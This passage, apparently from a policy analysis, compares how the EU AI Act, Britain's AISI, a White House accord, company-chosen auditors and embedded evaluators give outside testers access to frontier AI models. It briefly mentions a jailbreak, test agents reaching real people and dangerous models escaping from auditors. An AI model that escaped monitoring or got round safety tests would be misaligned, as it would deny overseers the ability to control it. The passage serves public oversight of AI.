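These powers would have fixed some of the weaknesses in the British system. AISI cannot require a company to hand over its policies or test results, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But the Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before it is sold, so a developer can release a model before answering the Commission's questions. The rules mainly cover models supplied in the EU, so they largely exclude an American company that offers a model only to American organisations.

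The Commission has less testing experience than AISI. In 2025 it said its AI Office, which enforces these rules, had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research funding, innovation and other parts of the Act. AISI has over 100 technical staff working only on the risks of advanced models. The Commission has tried to make up the difference by seeking contractors for technical work on AI safety, with a budget of about €9 million, and by setting up a panel of independent scientists who can alert it to dangerous models.

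It is unclear whether the Commission has used its evaluation or fining powers on any frontier model. Even this compulsory system depends partly on cooperation. The Commission encouraged developers to follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet their duties, and most of the large American companies signed it in 2025. Meta refused, though it must still obey the Act. The code contains technical detail that legislators could not have written into the law and that regulators would have trouble keeping up to date alone.

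### Auditors and evaluators whom the companies invite

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company promised to set up controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and to give an internal team the authority to carry them out. An outside auditor will check that the company has done both, and an independent committee of its board will oversee the team and study the auditor's reports.

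The auditors' task is therefore narrower than the two institutes' task. They will check whether a company follows its own controls, but the accord, as Cato describes it, does not require them to attack a model's safeguards or measure how well it hacks. They will report to the company's board, so the government and the public may not learn what they find. The accord might have helped a board notice that its engineers were running dangerous models without proper monitoring, but it would not have shown the White House in June how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

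The Cato Institute welcomed the companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, because licensing can slow new work and protect established firms. It argued that the accord still has some force, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break public promises. But it found that the accord does not specify when and how the government may intervene. The commission could act only after a company had broken a promise and someone outside the company had found out.

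Auditors whom companies choose and pay may lose the contract if they displease their client, a problem familiar from finance. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to them. The accord has the board committee, but nobody inspects the auditors. The Great American AI Act would add government licences for auditors. This would reduce the problem, but would not remove it if developers still paid the fees and could choose the most lenient licensed firm.

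Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British system of private auditing in which AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI for hospitals, utilities and other essential services. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories and inspectors, would approve the firms that met them. AISI already publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations that other national institutes and private testers use, and the government has an £11 million fund for new testing methods. If public bodies bought most of the tests, the auditors would depend less on developers for work. The scheme would help British buyers choose safe products, but AISI would still have trouble getting early access to models, since a hospital's auditor has no more right to test an unreleased American model than AISI does.

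Anthropic and OpenAI have offered much closer access than an annual audit. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. It is unclear whether any evaluators have started, who will choose them, and whether they can include government testers.

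Embedded evaluators would address the concern in the AISI directors' letter most directly. They could see a model while the company was still using it privately, ask engineers about a strange result and notice if a planned safety test never took place. But they might come to share the company's outlook, and the company could restrict what they saw or published, or end the arrangement. American bank regulators, who have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, know the first risk well. Those examiners, however, work for the government and have legal authority, so a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings.

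Amodei has since called for legislation too. In a second essay in November, he proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On 30 November he said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety. The delay is evidence that a company may restrain itself without a law, but it was Anthropic's own decision, and no outside tester in Britain or America could have required or extended it.

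### Would compulsion cost the testers their cooperation?

| Measure | Outside access to unreleased models | Power to stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Still voluntary | None | House committee stage in June, apparently not law |
| Great American AI Act | Through a compulsory licensed auditor | None | Unintroduced draft in July, apparently not law |
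| Byrne committee's proposed bill | Compulsory | Yes, through a new regulator | Awaiting the government's reply |
| EU AI Act | Documents and evaluations on demand, with no approval before sale | Can restrict or withdraw a model | In force, use unclear |
| White House accord | For auditors of companies' controls | None | Signed, voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | As each company decides | None | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |

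Opponents of legal compulsion point to what companies have shared voluntarily, such as the list of known weaknesses that Anthropic gave government testers in 2025. A law can require a company to hand over a model and a list of documents, but it can hardly require an engineer to mention that one part of the system looks fragile. A company facing a possible fine or ban may have its lawyers review everything and supply only what the law specifies. Testers would then have guaranteed access but might learn less from it.

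This is a drawback, but pressure and cooperation seem able to go together. Anthropic offered American testers closer access after the June suspension than before it. By April 2024, goodwill alone had not persuaded Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta to give AISI early access. A legal duty would also be fairer to the companies that cooperate, since currently a developer that delays a launch for government testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

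The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. AISI was testing models within months of its launch. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations, until more than five years later. A British bill in the next session would probably take effect well after the models that prompted it had become obsolete. Voluntary arrangements can also change quickly as models do, but that flexibility lets a company or the White House end one without notice, as AISI found in September.

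Private auditors would add capacity that neither institute can soon build, but they would create more places a dangerous model could escape from. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests that an outside partner had built for it, and AISI, which has more money and staff than most private firms, still let agents reach real people in July. A licence would therefore have to cover an auditor's computer security as well as its independence.

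A narrow law could avoid much of the expected loss of cooperation. It might require a developer planning to sell a frontier model in Britain to notify AISI a fixed number of days before launch and supply a version without safeguards, leaving everything else to voluntary agreement. Companies could comply cheaply, and AISI would be sure of access to most of the models it wants to see. Access to models offered only to Americans would still depend on the US government. Tom Ough, a writer for UnHerd quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could gain more leverage by developing open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres, but this would take years.

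In June, American officials had no duty to consult the centre, a problem that more access or more auditors would not have solved. Congress could create that duty by requiring a written assessment from the centre before officials can suspend a model. The duty would fall on officials, so it would not put companies' cooperation at risk. Neither of the two American bills, as Transformer describes them, includes this requirement.
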